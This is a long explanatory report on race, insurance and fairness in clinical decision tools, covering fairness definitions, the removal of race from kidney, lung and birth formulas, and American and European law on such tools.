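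One of these definitions requires equal admission rates across racial groups among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and also among applicants who would not. An efficient policy admits everyone above a cut-off, which may differ by group. Equalizing rates among those who would graduate ties one group's cut-off to the other's, and the number of places then fixes both. The college can't adjust them further, so rates among the other applicants will be equal only by coincidence.

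Counterfactual fairness can be even more restrictive. It requires that advice stay the same if the sensitive variable and everything it affects were different. In the college example, race affects earlier schooling and therefore test scores, and the only policy that meets this requirement gives every applicant the same chance of admission.

The same reasoning applies to a clinical tool. If the patient most likely to be recommended a drug has a 60% chance, counterfactual fairness requires the average chance among the patients he might have been with different insurance to be 60% too. No patient has a higher chance, so each of those patients must have exactly a 60% chance. If different insurance could have led to any possible medical record, those patients include everyone in the other group, and the same argument then covers everyone in his own. The tool would have to ignore kidney function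 if insurance could have affected it. It could still use a variable that insurance does not affect, such as age, so it might end up choosing treatments by age alone.

There are exceptions, such as when changing the sensitive variable would shift everyone's test score by the same known amount. A policy could then correct for the shift and still use the scores. Nilforoshan and colleagues think this condition would rarely hold in practice.

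The theorem about dominated policies assumes that the decision-makers agree on whether admitting each applicant is worthwhile and on how to rank applicants within a group, and differ only in how they compare groups. It also assumes that the value of admitting applicants varies smoothly, which is not true in the monitoring example, although the lottery there still fails both groups. Its most important assumption is that all the decision-makers judge a policy by its results, so it does not cover someone who thinks that race or insurance must not influence a decision, whatever the consequences. That person could accept the proof and keep the constraint, but would have to admit that the constraint may harm the people it is meant to protect.

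Allowing a tool to use the protected variable can make it possible to achieve fairness with much less loss of benefit. He and Guo (2020), in *Inherent Trade-offs in the Fair Allocation of Treatments*, studied policies for improving students' test scores. They found that fairness usually reduced the overall benefit, but that preferential treatment for protected groups could sometimes increase it greatly without making the policy unfair.

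### How much each rule values a recovery

Developers can make the value judgement in these rules explicit by asking how much a recovery in an uninsured patient should count compared with one in an insured patient. Call this weight w. For a tool that knows only whether patients have a referral, the serious options are worth:

- 10 − 4w if everyone gets the drug;
- 8 − 0.8w if only patients with a referral get it;
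- 0 if nobody gets it.

Treating patients with a referral is best when w is between 0.625 and 10. This range includes the ordinary view that all recoveries count equally, and the view that recoveries among the uninsured should count two or five times as much because the uninsured start from a worse position. Treating nobody, as RISE does, is best only if one recovery among the uninsured is worth more than 10 among the insured.

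Treating everyone is best only if a recovery in an uninsured patient counts for less than five-eighths of one in an insured patient, and hardly anyone who wants to withhold insurance from the tool would defend that weighting. The case for population averaging or equal treatment rates in this example therefore has to rest on the belief that using a stand-in, or treating groups at different rates, is wrong in itself, rather than on health. People do hold such beliefs, and a hospital might reasonably decide that patients' trust is worth losing 1.2 recoveries, but it should know that fewer uninsured patients would recover as a result.

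These weights are specific to the example. If the drug had helped the uninsured by 1 point instead of harming them, treating everyone would have been best for both groups.

### Arranging the monitoring

All of these rules take the drug's effect on uninsured patients as given. That effect is an average loss of 4 points, which is little help in identifying which of them the drug harms. Plecko and Bareinboim show that we can learn only the difference between the number of patients a treatment helps and the number it harms from recovery rates. If recovery falls from 50% to 46%, the drug could harm 4 of every 100 uninsured patients and help none, or it could harm 50 and help 46.

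Suppose that monitoring explains the whole difference. Of the 100 uninsured patients, 30 can attend the appointments and gain 10 points from the drug, like the insured. The other 70 cannot attend, and lose 10 points. Together they lose 4 points on average, as before. A tool that uses the patient's ability to attend, a more direct variable than insurance, would recommend the drug to the 100 insured patients and these 30. It would gain 13 recoveries, 3 more than a tool that uses insurance, without treating patients differently because of how they pay.

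If the hospital also arranged monitoring for the remaining 70 patients, it could give everyone the drug and gain 20 recoveries. The tool would then need neither insurance nor referral, and the rules would all lead to the same choice. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the cost of monitoring 70 people to obtain 7 more recoveries.

The developer would first have to check that monitoring explains the difference. Hospital records may show which patients attended their appointments, but patients who felt unwell on the drug may have stopped coming, so attendance is partly a result of the treatment. The tool needs information, collected before treatment starts, on whether each patient is able to attend. Few hospitals record this, so someone would have to start asking patients. A trial that offered monitoring to a random half of the uninsured patients taking the drug would provide much better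 evidence, and the developer could then retrain the tool on their outcomes.

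## What happened when race was removed from clinical formulas

Since about 2020, American medicine has been removing race from many of the formulas doctors use, for both ethical and legal reasons. *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026), a brief from the health-policy research organisation KFF, reports that a growing number of specialties and institutions have moved away from race-based tools. The Markup's *Is the patient Black?* (2025) reports that in March 2025, 42 risk calculators, 15 medications, five devices, five laboratory results and one therapy recommendation still took race or ethnicity into account. A brief publicised by the foundation CHCF (2026) recommends that California's health systems list the race-based tools still running on their computers.

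The removal of race from clinical formulas is the closest real evidence on what happens when a clinical tool loses a sensitive variable. But most of these formulas measure organ function or predict risk, not how much a treatment helps, so removing race from them does not test a treatment rule that adjusts for race in the analysis and then leaves it out of the deployed tool.

### Kidney function

Doctors usually estimate kidney function rather than measure it directly, using an equation that includes age, sex and the blood level of creatinine, a waste product. The equation in wide use from 2009 multiplied the estimate by 1.159 if the patient was Black, because Black participants in the underlying studies had better measured kidney function, on average, than other participants with the same creatinine level.

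The race multiplier mattered most near a threshold. American patients begin to earn waiting time for a deceased donor's kidney when their estimated kidney function falls to 20, or when they start dialysis. The same blood test result that gave a White patient an estimate of 18 would give a Black patient of the same age and sex an estimate of 21, and only the White patient would start to earn time.

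In 2021, a task force of two American kidney organisations recommended a new equation for estimating kidney function without race. Its developers had compared estimates from several versions with directly measured kidney function. The table gives the median errors, in the same units as the estimates.

| Equation | Black patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 equation | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
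| 2009 equation with the multiplier deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021 equation, refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

Deleting the multiplier puts nearly all of the error on Black patients. Refitting the equation spreads the error across Black patients and others, but the difference between the groups hardly changes (7.6 points with deletion and 7.5 with refitting). *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment* objects to the 2021 equation because the same estimate now corresponds to different true kidney function in the two groups.

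Measuring cystatin C, another substance that the kidneys filter, alongside creatinine can reduce the problem. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, a systematic review, found that equations using both substances gave estimates that were too high by an average of 1.8 points in both Black and non-Black participants. The figure for Black participants is imprecise, with a plausible range from 6.1 too high to 2.6 too low.

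The old equation was also less accurate for sick patients than its average error suggests. Zelnick, Leca and colleagues (2021), in *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient for Race*, followed 1,658 Black adults with chronic kidney disease and found that the usual estimates poorly matched measured kidney function. Without the race term, these patients would have reached the transplant threshold sooner.

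The new equation spread quickly. By late October 2022, laboratories were using it for 70% of recent results in Epic's Cosmos database, according to *Retaining Race*. Physician's Weekly summarises a projection, based on national survey data from 44,360 people, of what would happen if every laboratory switched. In that projection, 434,000 Black adults could be newly diagnosed with chronic kidney disease, and about 5.5 million other adults would lose their diagnosis.

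A lower estimate of kidney function can bring a patient an earlier referral and a place on the transplant waiting list, but it can also lead doctors to reduce the doses of some drugs and turn down people who want to donate a kidney. Doctors use the same estimate for all these decisions, so the equation cannot be adjusted for one without affecting the others.

### Giving back waiting time

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for distributing donated organs in the United States, barred race-based estimates of kidney function on 27 July 2022. The change helped only patients whom doctors had not yet assessed. Black patients already on the waiting list kept the later start dates that the old equation had given them. From 5 January 2023, the OPTN therefore required every kidney transplant programme to identify Black candidates who would have qualified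 earlier without the race term and apply to have their lost waiting time restored. *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (Poff, 2025) describes both rules.

HealthDay's *Wait time modification policy tied to increase in kidney transplants* (2026) reports that 21,119 candidates had regained a median of 1.7 years of waiting time each by June 2025. It describes a study by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues that compared transplant trends before and after the policy among 181,314 candidates, 31% of them Black. When the policy began, the rate for Black candidates rose by 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings. The rate for everyone else rose by 0.6, which is too small to distinguish from no change. Both rates then declined slowly at the same pace, so Black candidates kept their gain relative to others.

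HCPLive (2026) reports no significant change in living-donor kidney transplants for either group. Waiting time does not determine who receives these transplants, so this result makes it less likely that the comparison over time mistook some other event for the effect of the policy.

This is the best evidence that correcting a race-based formula changed the treatment patients received, and the correction itself used race. Poff explains that programmes check a candidate's registered race first when deciding eligibility, so they do not assess White candidates. Programmes must now have a written procedure for confirming each new candidate's race, and some commenters on the proposal worried that it would exclude candidates of mixed background. If the network had deleted race from its records as well as from the equation, it could not have found the patients the equation had delayed.

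The correction also depended on old laboratory results, which not every patient had. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* reports that, of 274 eligible Black patients at one transplant centre, about 40% received a correction and 38% could not because the necessary results were missing. Nationally, 32% of Black candidates' listings received extra time in the first year, and the share varied between centres. Jesse Schold, a transplant researcher quoted in *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting List* (Glasgow, 2026), suspects that patients with better access to care also had more of the old results. If so, income and insurance partly determined which Black patients were compensated for the race-based formula.

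In 2024 the OPTN also removed the donor's race and hepatitis C status from the index that ranks donated kidneys, which had marked down kidneys from Black donors. *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile Index Rescoring* found that hospitals used a larger share of donated kidneys in the following year. However, the share rose for donors of every race, so the removal of race cannot explain the whole increase.

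### Lung function

Doctors test a patient's lungs by measuring how much air the patient can blow out and how fast, then comparing the result with the one expected for a healthy person of the same age, height and sex. The standard 2012 equations for calculating the expected result also used race. They predicted lower values for Black patients, so a Black patient's result had to be lower than a White patient's before a doctor would call it abnormal.

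In 2023, the American Thoracic Society recommended a single equation for everyone, called GLI Global. *Pediatric Pulmonology Year in Review 2024* explains that it is a weighted average of the old race-specific equations. Its developers used race to build the equation and then averaged race out, much as Pope and Sydnor proposed for models that set prices. Of the formulas discussed here, GLI Global is built most like a tool that uses race in the analysis and withholds it afterwards, but it describes healthy lungs, not the effect of a treatment.

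In *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation*, the race-neutral equation raised the rated severity of lung disease for 22.8% of Black patients and lowered it for 19.3% of White patients, with almost no changes in the opposite direction in either group.

Diao, He and colleagues (2024), in *Implications of Race Adjustment in Lung-Function Equations*, estimated that removing race from the equations could reclassify the breathing problems of about 12.5 million people in the United States. Impairment without blocked airways would become 141% more common among Black people and 69% less common among White people. Yearly disability payments could rise by more than $1 billion for Black veterans and fall by $0.5 billion for White veterans. These figures come from applying the new equation to old measurements, and the Department of Veterans Affairs has questioned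 them, according to AHCJ's *How to cover the new race-free lung function calculator*, a guide for health journalists.

Unlike with kidney tests, using race does not seem to make lung test results more informative. *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* (2025) cites studies in which the link between poor lung function and risk of death was similar across races, and in which adjusting for race did not improve predictions of clinical events or surgical complications. *Adopting Global Lung Function Initiative Reference Equations Alters Pulmonary Function Testing Interpretation* (2026) cites growing evidence that the averaged equation predicts breathlessness, walking distance, quality of life and death at least as well as the race-specific ones. A likely explanation is that some of the "healthy" Black people whose data were used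 for the old equations had grown up with polluted air or other disadvantages, so the equations counted the resulting damage as normal.

A worse lung function rating can support a patient's claim for disability payments or a place on the lung transplant list. It can also disqualify someone from working as a firefighter, or lead a surgeon to decide that removing part of a cancerous lung would be too dangerous.

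Removing race can also leave everyone with a standard that came from one group. *Adopting Global Lung Function Initiative Reference Equations* notes that the recommended equations for two related tests, which measure total lung capacity and how well gas passes into the blood, come from White populations. These equations do not use a patient's race, but that does not make them accurate for patients who are not White.

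### Vaginal birth after a caesarean

A woman who has had a caesarean can plan another one or try for a vaginal birth. If the attempt fails, she will need an unplanned caesarean, which carries more risk than a planned one. In 2007, American researchers published a calculator that estimates the chance of success. *Reexamining the use of race in medical algorithms* reports that the calculator lowered the estimate for women identified as Black or Hispanic.

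The 2007 formula for predicting successful vaginal birth after a caesarean gives Black and Hispanic women much lower estimates than otherwise similar White women. For a 30-year-old with a body mass index of 30, no previous vaginal birth and an earlier caesarean for a reason unlikely to recur, it gives a 69% chance if she is White and 53% if she is Black or Hispanic. In a 2020 critique of race in clinical formulas, David Jones and his co-authors noted that marital status and type of insurance were also associated with success in the original study, but the developers left both out of the formula while keeping race.

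*Automating Racism* examined how clinicians used the calculator in 2019 and 2020. The researchers interviewed 17 obstetricians and midwives and 31 patients at four sites, and recorded 14 appointments. When clinicians applied a strict cut-off, they steered Black and Hispanic women with low scores towards another caesarean. With a cut-off of 60%, the 30-year-old in the example would be encouraged to attempt a vaginal birth only if she were White. Some clinicians did not explain how the calculator worked, so patients had to find out for themselves that race had lowered their score. The study was too small to show how often such steering happened nationally, but it does show how clinicians turn a prediction into a treatment rule by applying a cut-off.

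In 2021, the developers of the vaginal birth after cesarean calculator replaced race and ethnicity with whether the patient had needed treatment for chronic high blood pressure. The new version ranked patients about as well as the old one. *Understanding Clinician Knowledge About Race Adjustment in the Vaginal Birth After Cesarean Calculator* reports that an earlier adaptation for use outside the United States had already left out race, which was found to be unimportant.

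The effect on births is much less clear. *Racial, Ethnic, and Geographic Differences in Vaginal Birth After Cesarean Delivery in the US* found that the national rate rose by nearly half between 2011 and 2021, with the largest rise among Hispanic women and the smallest among Black women. The data end in the year the calculator was revised, so they cannot show the revision's effect. They suggest that the calculator was not the main influence on the trend, because it had lowered the predicted chance of a successful vaginal birth by almost the same amount for both groups.

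It is also unclear whether more attempts at vaginal birth would benefit these women. In *Severe Maternal Morbidity by Race and Ethnicity and Birth Mode*, Black and Latina women had severe complications more often after a planned caesarean than after a vaginal birth, while White women had similar rates after both. However, a woman can only choose to attempt a vaginal birth, and the study counted failed attempts separately, as unplanned caesareans. A fair comparison for her decision would combine successful and failed attempts.

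### Drugs for high blood pressure

Treatment guidelines have also used race directly. The main American blood pressure guideline of 2017 recommended starting most Black patients on a thiazide diuretic or a calcium channel blocker. For other patients, it listed ACE inhibitors and angiotensin receptor blockers as equally suitable. The 2019 guideline from NICE, the body that advises the health service in England, recommended a calcium channel blocker first for people of Black African or African-Caribbean family origin at any age, unless they had type 2 diabetes. For other people without type 2 diabetes, it recommended this only from the age of 55.

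The strongest evidence for treating Black patients differently comes from ALLHAT, an American trial of more than 33,000 people, about a third of them Black, that reported in 2002. Among Black participants, strokes were 40% more common on lisinopril, an ACE inhibitor, than on a diuretic, while the two drugs did equally well among everyone else. Race is therefore an effect modifier here, whatever underlying factors it stands for. The trial assigned drugs at random, so income and insurance could not have confounded the comparison.

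The result is less relevant to ordinary practice than it seems, because most patients need more than one drug and doctors commonly add a diuretic or a calcium channel blocker to an ACE inhibitor. The trial's design discouraged these combinations, so Black patients on lisinopril had higher blood pressure throughout. In *First line drug treatment for hypertension and reductions in blood pressure according to age and ethnicity*, Sinnott, Douglas and colleagues (2020) used British general practice records to compare patients who started different drugs in routine care. They found no good evidence that choosing drugs by age and ethnicity lowers blood pressure further, although they had too few Black patients to rule out a benefit for them.

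This is one of the few cases where we can roughly judge the loss from leaving race out of a treatment rule. A rule that started everyone on a diuretic would have protected Black patients in ALLHAT from the extra strokes without causing more strokes among the others. Knowing a patient's race would be more useful if each group did clearly better on a different drug. A doctor can also recheck a patient's blood pressure after a few weeks, which is more informative than race or age, and change the drug if necessary.

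### When leaving race out made predictions worse

In the kidney, lung and birth formulas, including race made Black patients look healthier or less likely to succeed, which tended to keep care from them. Other studies have found the opposite problem, in which a model without race misses patients from minority groups.

Khor and colleagues (2023), in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, studied 4,230 patients in southern California who had undergone surgery for bowel cancer. They built models to predict whose cancer would return, which could help doctors decide whom to monitor closely. The table gives the false-negative rate, the share of recurrences that occurred in patients a model had classified as low-risk.

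| | Hispanic patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Model without race and ethnicity | 12.0% | 3.1% |
| Model with race and ethnicity | 9.2% | 7.9% |

Adding race nearly closed the gap, and Khor and colleagues conclude that simply omitting it could worsen disparities. But the gap narrowed mostly because the model missed more recurrences among White patients. The improvement for Hispanic patients, from 12.0% to 9.2%, is well within the margin of error. The study is good evidence that a model without race can perform worse for some groups than others, but weaker evidence that adding race helps those groups. More complex models, including separate ones for each group, did no better, probably because the groups were small.

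In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities in data quality*, Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) identified a reason why including race might help. A family history of bowel cancer is an important warning sign, but what doctors know about it depends on what relatives were told and what someone wrote down. Among 77,836 adults in the American South, a reported family history predicted cancer better for White participants than for Black participants. A model without race gave "no family history" the same weight for everyone and underestimated the risk for Black participants. With race added, the model predicted cancer better and classified more Black participants as high-risk, which could lead to offers of screening.

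Suppose that 10% of Black patients and 10% of White patients have a relative with the disease, and that this triples their own risk from 1% to 3%. If the records capture every such relative for White patients, those with no recorded family history have a 1% risk. If the records miss half of them for Black patients, about one in 19 of those with no recorded family history does have an affected relative, and the group's average risk is about 1.1%. With a stronger risk factor or worse records, the difference could be enough to change a recommendation. In such a model, race indicates how complete the records are, so it would be unnecessary if family history were recorded properly.

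More accurate predictions sometimes improve decisions only slightly, a pattern found for heart disease, cancer and diabetes. *Reevaluating the role of race and ethnicity in diabetes screening* (Coots et al., 2023) found that including race made estimates of diabetes risk considerably more accurate but would not have changed the screening advice for most people. Those whose advice would have changed had risks close to the threshold for screening.

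### Predicting who will be admitted to hospital

Using race can also make a model match the records more closely without making it better for patients. *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* used data from 376,211 emergency visits to a Boston hospital. The researchers trained two neural networks to predict admission from the patient's age, sex, main complaint, vital signs, triage level, and time and means of arrival, and gave one of them the patient's race as well. Both networks had the same starting weights and batches of data, and the researchers repeated the training 50 times so that chance differences in training would not be mistaken for an effect of race.

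The models with and without race had the same overall accuracy, 76.8%. Using race raised the average predicted chance of admission by 1.9 percentage points for White patients, and lowered it by 3.1 points for Black patients and 5.0 points for Hispanic patients. These shifts nearly disappeared when the researchers shuffled the race labels among patients in a version of the data with equal-sized groups, so the labels themselves were responsible.

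The effect on which patients the model flagged was larger. Doctors admitted 284 of every 1,000 Black patients in the test data. The model without race correctly flagged 152 of them and wrongly flagged 82 patients who were not admitted. The model with race correctly flagged 123 and wrongly flagged 51. These differences almost cancel in the accuracy figure, but missing a patient who needs a bed is usually a worse mistake than preparing a bed for a patient who goes home.

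Both models predicted whether doctors had admitted a patient, not whether the patient needed admission. Doctors had admitted 43% of White patients, 29% of Black patients and 25% of Hispanic patients. Some of this difference may be appropriate, for example if patients without a regular doctor come to the emergency department with milder complaints. Some may reflect unequal treatment, or patients who refused admission because of the cost. The data contain too little about income and insurance to separate these explanations. If part of the difference is unjustified, adding race led the model to reproduce it in its predictions.

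### Why the results differ

The study by Zink and colleagues and the emergency-admission study both used imperfect records, but they support opposite conclusions about including race. Zink and colleagues found the flaw in an input, family history. The outcome, cancer diagnosis, is fairly reliable, so race helps the model correct for the bad input. In the emergency records, the outcome itself may be flawed. A model would then have nothing to correct it against, and including race would only help the model reproduce the flaw more precisely.

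What race stands for also affects how well it can be replaced, and who gains when a formula uses it.

| Tool | What race probably stood for | Effect of using race on minority patients |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney equation | A difference in creatinine that nobody has fully explained | Later transplant listing, but higher drug doses |
| Lung equations | Partly past living conditions | Milder ratings of disease |
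| Birth calculator | Illness, circumstances and earlier care | Less encouragement to attempt a vaginal birth |
| Bowel cancer risk | Poorly recorded family history | More offers of screening |
| Emergency admission | Circumstances and doctors' past decisions | Fewer patients flagged |

If race is a proxy for biology that a test can measure, the test is the better input, as cystatin C is for estimating kidney function. If it is a proxy for a patient's present circumstances, the best response may be to change those circumstances. If it is a proxy for past circumstances that have damaged the patient's health, adjusting for race can hide the damage, as it seems to have done in lung function formulas.

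The last column explains much of the politics. Campaigners have mostly sought to remove race from tools where its use reduced access to care, while researchers who defend its use tend to cite tools where it increases access. But a formula's accuracy is separate from its effect on access. The kidney multiplier reduced the average error for Black patients slightly less than the 2021 equation did, and narrowed the difference in error between the groups, but it also delayed transplants. A different equation, a different threshold or restored waiting time could remedy an unfair transplant queue, but each has different effects on everyone else who uses the estimate.

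### Removing race from an adjustment

Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people and most patients with kidney failure, rates dialysis centres partly by how many of their patients die. To rate them fairly, it has to adjust for differences between their patients, and these adjustments included race and ethnicity. In July 2025, it stopped collecting some of this information. Brown University's *Study shows a small change in dialysis mortality calculations could have big impacts* (2026) describes an analysis which found that this change could make thousands of centres appear to perform better or worse, even if their care stayed the same.

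Patients may choose a centre by its rating, so removing race from the rating could affect where they are treated, even though no doctor or patient ever entered race into a tool. But the old adjustment also had a possible flaw. If some centres give Black patients worse care, adjusting for race may hide this by counting the higher death rate as expected. Medicare could check for this by publishing each centre's results separately by race, but only if it still collects the data.

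## What the law requires of these tools

A developer might adjust for race during the analysis, then leave it out of the deployed tool. Whether this is lawful depends on whether the law bars sensitive variables as inputs to advice, whether it restricts their use in training, and whether it covers variables that stand in for them. American and European law differ on these points, and American law changed considerably in 2026.

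### The American rule on decision tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 law that expanded American health coverage, forbids discrimination on the basis of race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. Nearly every American hospital receives some. The detailed regulations, written by the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), appear in eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024). One of them, 45 CFR 92.210, deals with "patient care decision support tools". It defines these as anything, automated or not, that a provider uses to support clinical decisions, so it covers a printed formula as well as a language model. The rule has three parts:

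1. A provider must not discriminate on any of the six grounds through its use of such tools.
2. It must make "reasonable efforts" to identify tools with inputs that measure any of the six characteristics.
3. For each tool it identifies, it must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination.

The second and third duties took effect on 1 May 2025 and are ongoing, so a single review is not enough. When HHS published the rule in 2024, it said it would consider a provider's size and resources, what the developer had disclosed about the tool, and whether the provider had a process for evaluating tools. All three duties fall on the provider. A software company that receives no federal money has no duties under the rule, although it usually knows much more than the hospital about how its tool works.

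The rule does not ban race as an input. Using race triggers the duties to identify the tool and reduce the risk of discrimination, but the rule does not specify when different advice for different races becomes discriminatory. A hospital could reasonably defend a tool that suggests a sickle-cell test more often for Black patients, but it would have more trouble defending one that delays their treatment.

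The rule does not mention training either. A tool that used race only to adjust for confounding has no race field when a doctor uses it, so the most natural reading is that the second duty does not apply. But the regulation's phrase "input variables or factors" is vague enough that a cautious hospital would put the tool on its list anyway.

The second duty, too, mostly does not cover stand-ins such as neighbourhood, which is correlated with race but does not measure it. The general ban on discrimination still applies if a hospital deliberately uses neighbourhood as a substitute for race, but it is much less certain whether the ban covers unintended effects.

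In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down provisions of the Section 1557 regulations that extended the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity. HHS confirms in the Federal Register (2026) that the rest of the regulations remain in force, and its list of affected sections does not include 92.210. HHS also plans to propose new Section 1557 regulations. In *Trump Administration Releases the Long Overdue 2026 Unified Agenda*, the Center for Reproductive Rights expects these to concern sex discrimination, but HHS had not published the text when the article appeared.

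### The retreat from disparate impact

A policy has a disparate impact if it disadvantages people with a protected attribute without mentioning that attribute. Disparate-impact liability makes some of these policies unlawful even when nobody intended to discriminate, so it is the part of American law best suited to dealing with variables that stand in for a protected attribute.

For decades, federal agencies applied this standard to race under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to abandon disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The Department of Justice (2025) removed it from its Title VI regulations that December. On 23 July 2026, HHS announced the same change, effective immediately. HHS argues that the statute forbids only intentional discrimination and that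 the old regulations encouraged hospitals to balance their results by race.

LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* reports that the department's Title VI regulations no longer forbid criteria that have the effect of discriminating by race. They also no longer require providers that discriminated in the past to take affirmative action to overcome the effects, or expressly allow providers to give special consideration to race when a group is poorly served. Deleting that permission does not by itself prohibit such measures, but it gives a hospital less legal support for a correction that uses race, like the one that restored waiting time to Black kidney patients. The Section 1557 regulations still allow "nondiscriminatory steps" to overcome conditions that have limited a group's participation.

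The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals, including patients, cannot bring disparate-impact claims under Title VI. Section 1557 might allow these claims, but the Supreme Court has not settled the question, according to CHLPI (2025), a health-law centre at Harvard. The court could have settled it in *CVS v. Doe*, which concerned an insurance plan that required people with HIV to get their medicines by mail, but it dismissed the case without deciding. The Section 1557 regulations also require providers to follow HHS's Title VI regulations, so the deletions of July 2026 seem to weaken Section 1557's protection against racial disparate impact too.

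KFF's *The Growing Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2026) describes a study in which Black patients waited 33% longer than others because a scheduling tool used employment, postcode, insurance type and past missed appointments. Before July 2026, HHS could have challenged a tool like this because of its effects. Under Title VI, it now needs evidence of intent to discriminate, as it would for a treatment tool that uses postcode and insurance.

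HHS says it will still consider statistics alongside other evidence of intentional discrimination, so a hospital that discovers a large racial gap and keeps the tool without a good explanation takes some legal risk. Pillsbury's *US DOJ Rescinds Disparate Impact Rule* points to a tension between the rescission and the Attorney General's July 2025 guidance, which recommended that organisations receiving federal money check the racial impact of apparently neutral criteria. The guidance, which is only advice, also warns against choosing neutral criteria as substitutes for race. A hospital that selected postcodes to reach more Black patients could face this objection.

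HHS still enforces the ban on intentional discrimination, including under Section 1557. In September 2026, it found that Duke University's medical school had violated Title VI and Section 1557 in its admissions (HHS, 2026), though the case did not concern treatment.

States can give patients more protection than Section 1557 does. Colorado passed a law in 2024 that requires health providers and insurers to take steps against algorithmic discrimination. KFF reported in April 2026 that the state had postponed the law, and that the Department of Justice had set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy.

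### Income and insurance

Section 1557 prohibits discrimination on six grounds, and neither income nor insurance status is one of them. An American hospital can therefore usually let them influence treatment advice without violating federal anti-discrimination law, so most of the protection against this has to come from the hospital's own ethical standards.

One exception is a 1986 law that requires Medicare-participating hospitals with emergency departments to examine and stabilise emergency patients whether or not they can pay. The hospital must not delay this to ask about insurance. A triage tool that gave uninsured patients a lower priority could easily lead a hospital to break this law.

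Insurance can also be a proxy for a protected attribute. Medicare coverage is strongly associated with age, and also with disability, since younger people usually qualify because they are disabled. HHS's July 2026 change was limited to Title VI, so it did not alter the separate regulations on age and disability discrimination.

### Disclosing what a tool uses

Hospitals depend on disclosure to identify a tool's inputs. ONC (2024), the federal office responsible for health-records software, set the main federal disclosure requirement in a rule for its certification programme. The criterion for "decision support interventions", 45 CFR 170.315(b)(11), requires developers of certified records software to state whether the predictive tools they supply with it use race, ethnicity, language, sex, date of birth or data on social determinants of health, such as housing, as inputs. Developers must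 also describe the training data and what they did to reduce bias.

The requirement makes a tool's use of race visible without restricting it. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains that it applies when a developer supplies the tool as part of certified software, so it does not cover a hospital that builds its own model. Insurance status is not a separate item on the list. A developer whose tool used race only for adjustment could truthfully report that race was not an input, but should mention the adjustment when describing how it reduced bias.

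The office may soon stop requiring these disclosures. On 29 December 2025, it published a proposed rule, HTI-5, with comments due by 27 February 2026, according to ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. The rule would remove all of the requirements, which ASTP/ONC calls the AI "model card". Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation* reports that the office cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. Developers' duties will not change unless the office adopts the proposal. If it does, hospitals will still have to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, but they will have to obtain the information through their contracts.

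The criticism about usefulness is partly right, since a busy doctor is unlikely to read a long list of a model's properties before prescribing. But the people who choose and monitor the hospital's tools need this information most, and knowing whether race is an input helps them.

### European data protection and discrimination law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits the collection and use of personal data, regardless of what a tool later recommends. It forbids processing "special categories" of data, including health data and data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, unless an exception applies. The exceptions include explicit consent, the provision of health care, and scientific research with suitable safeguards.

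A hospital needs an exception to train almost any treatment tool, because the rest of the patient's record is health data. Including race is therefore less of an added obstacle than it first appears. The hospital must still show that it needs race, because the GDPR limits personal data to what is necessary for the purpose. Evidence that race may confound the comparison is a good reason to use it in training. The same principle counts against collecting race from new patients if the deployed tool doesn't use it.

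The GDPR is stricter about decisions that a computer makes alone. If such a decision has significant effects, it cannot rest on special-category data without explicit consent or a substantial public interest recognised in law. A doctor's review would normally take a treatment tool outside this rule. However, the EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it. A hospital whose doctors accept nearly every recommendation might face a similar argument.

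Neither income nor insurance status is a special category, although a type of insurance that reveals a disability would be health data. The court has interpreted the categories broadly. In 2022 it held that the name of a person's partner could fall within them because it indirectly revealed sexual orientation. By the same reasoning, a developer who uses surnames or neighbourhoods to infer ethnicity is probably processing ethnic data.

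Anti-discrimination law addresses stand-ins more directly. The EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000 covers health care and forbids indirect discrimination, which resembles disparate impact. A practice that seems neutral but puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. In a 2015 case, a Bulgarian electricity company placed its meters at least six metres above the ground in a mostly Roma district, but within easy reach elsewhere. The court held that this could be discrimination even though the policy applied to everyone in the district. A hospital whose tool offered worse treatment in certain neighbourhoods would have to justify the difference in a similar way.

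### The AI Act's exception for detecting bias

The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or part of one, that needs an outside body's assessment. This includes most software that recommends treatments. Developers of high-risk systems must check their data for biases that could harm people's health or lead to unlawful discrimination. Article 10(5) lets them use special-category data for this purpose when strictly necessary. The conditions are demanding:

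- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough;
- the developer strictly controls access and does not pass the data to others;
- the developer records why the data were necessary;
- the developer deletes the data after correcting the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends.

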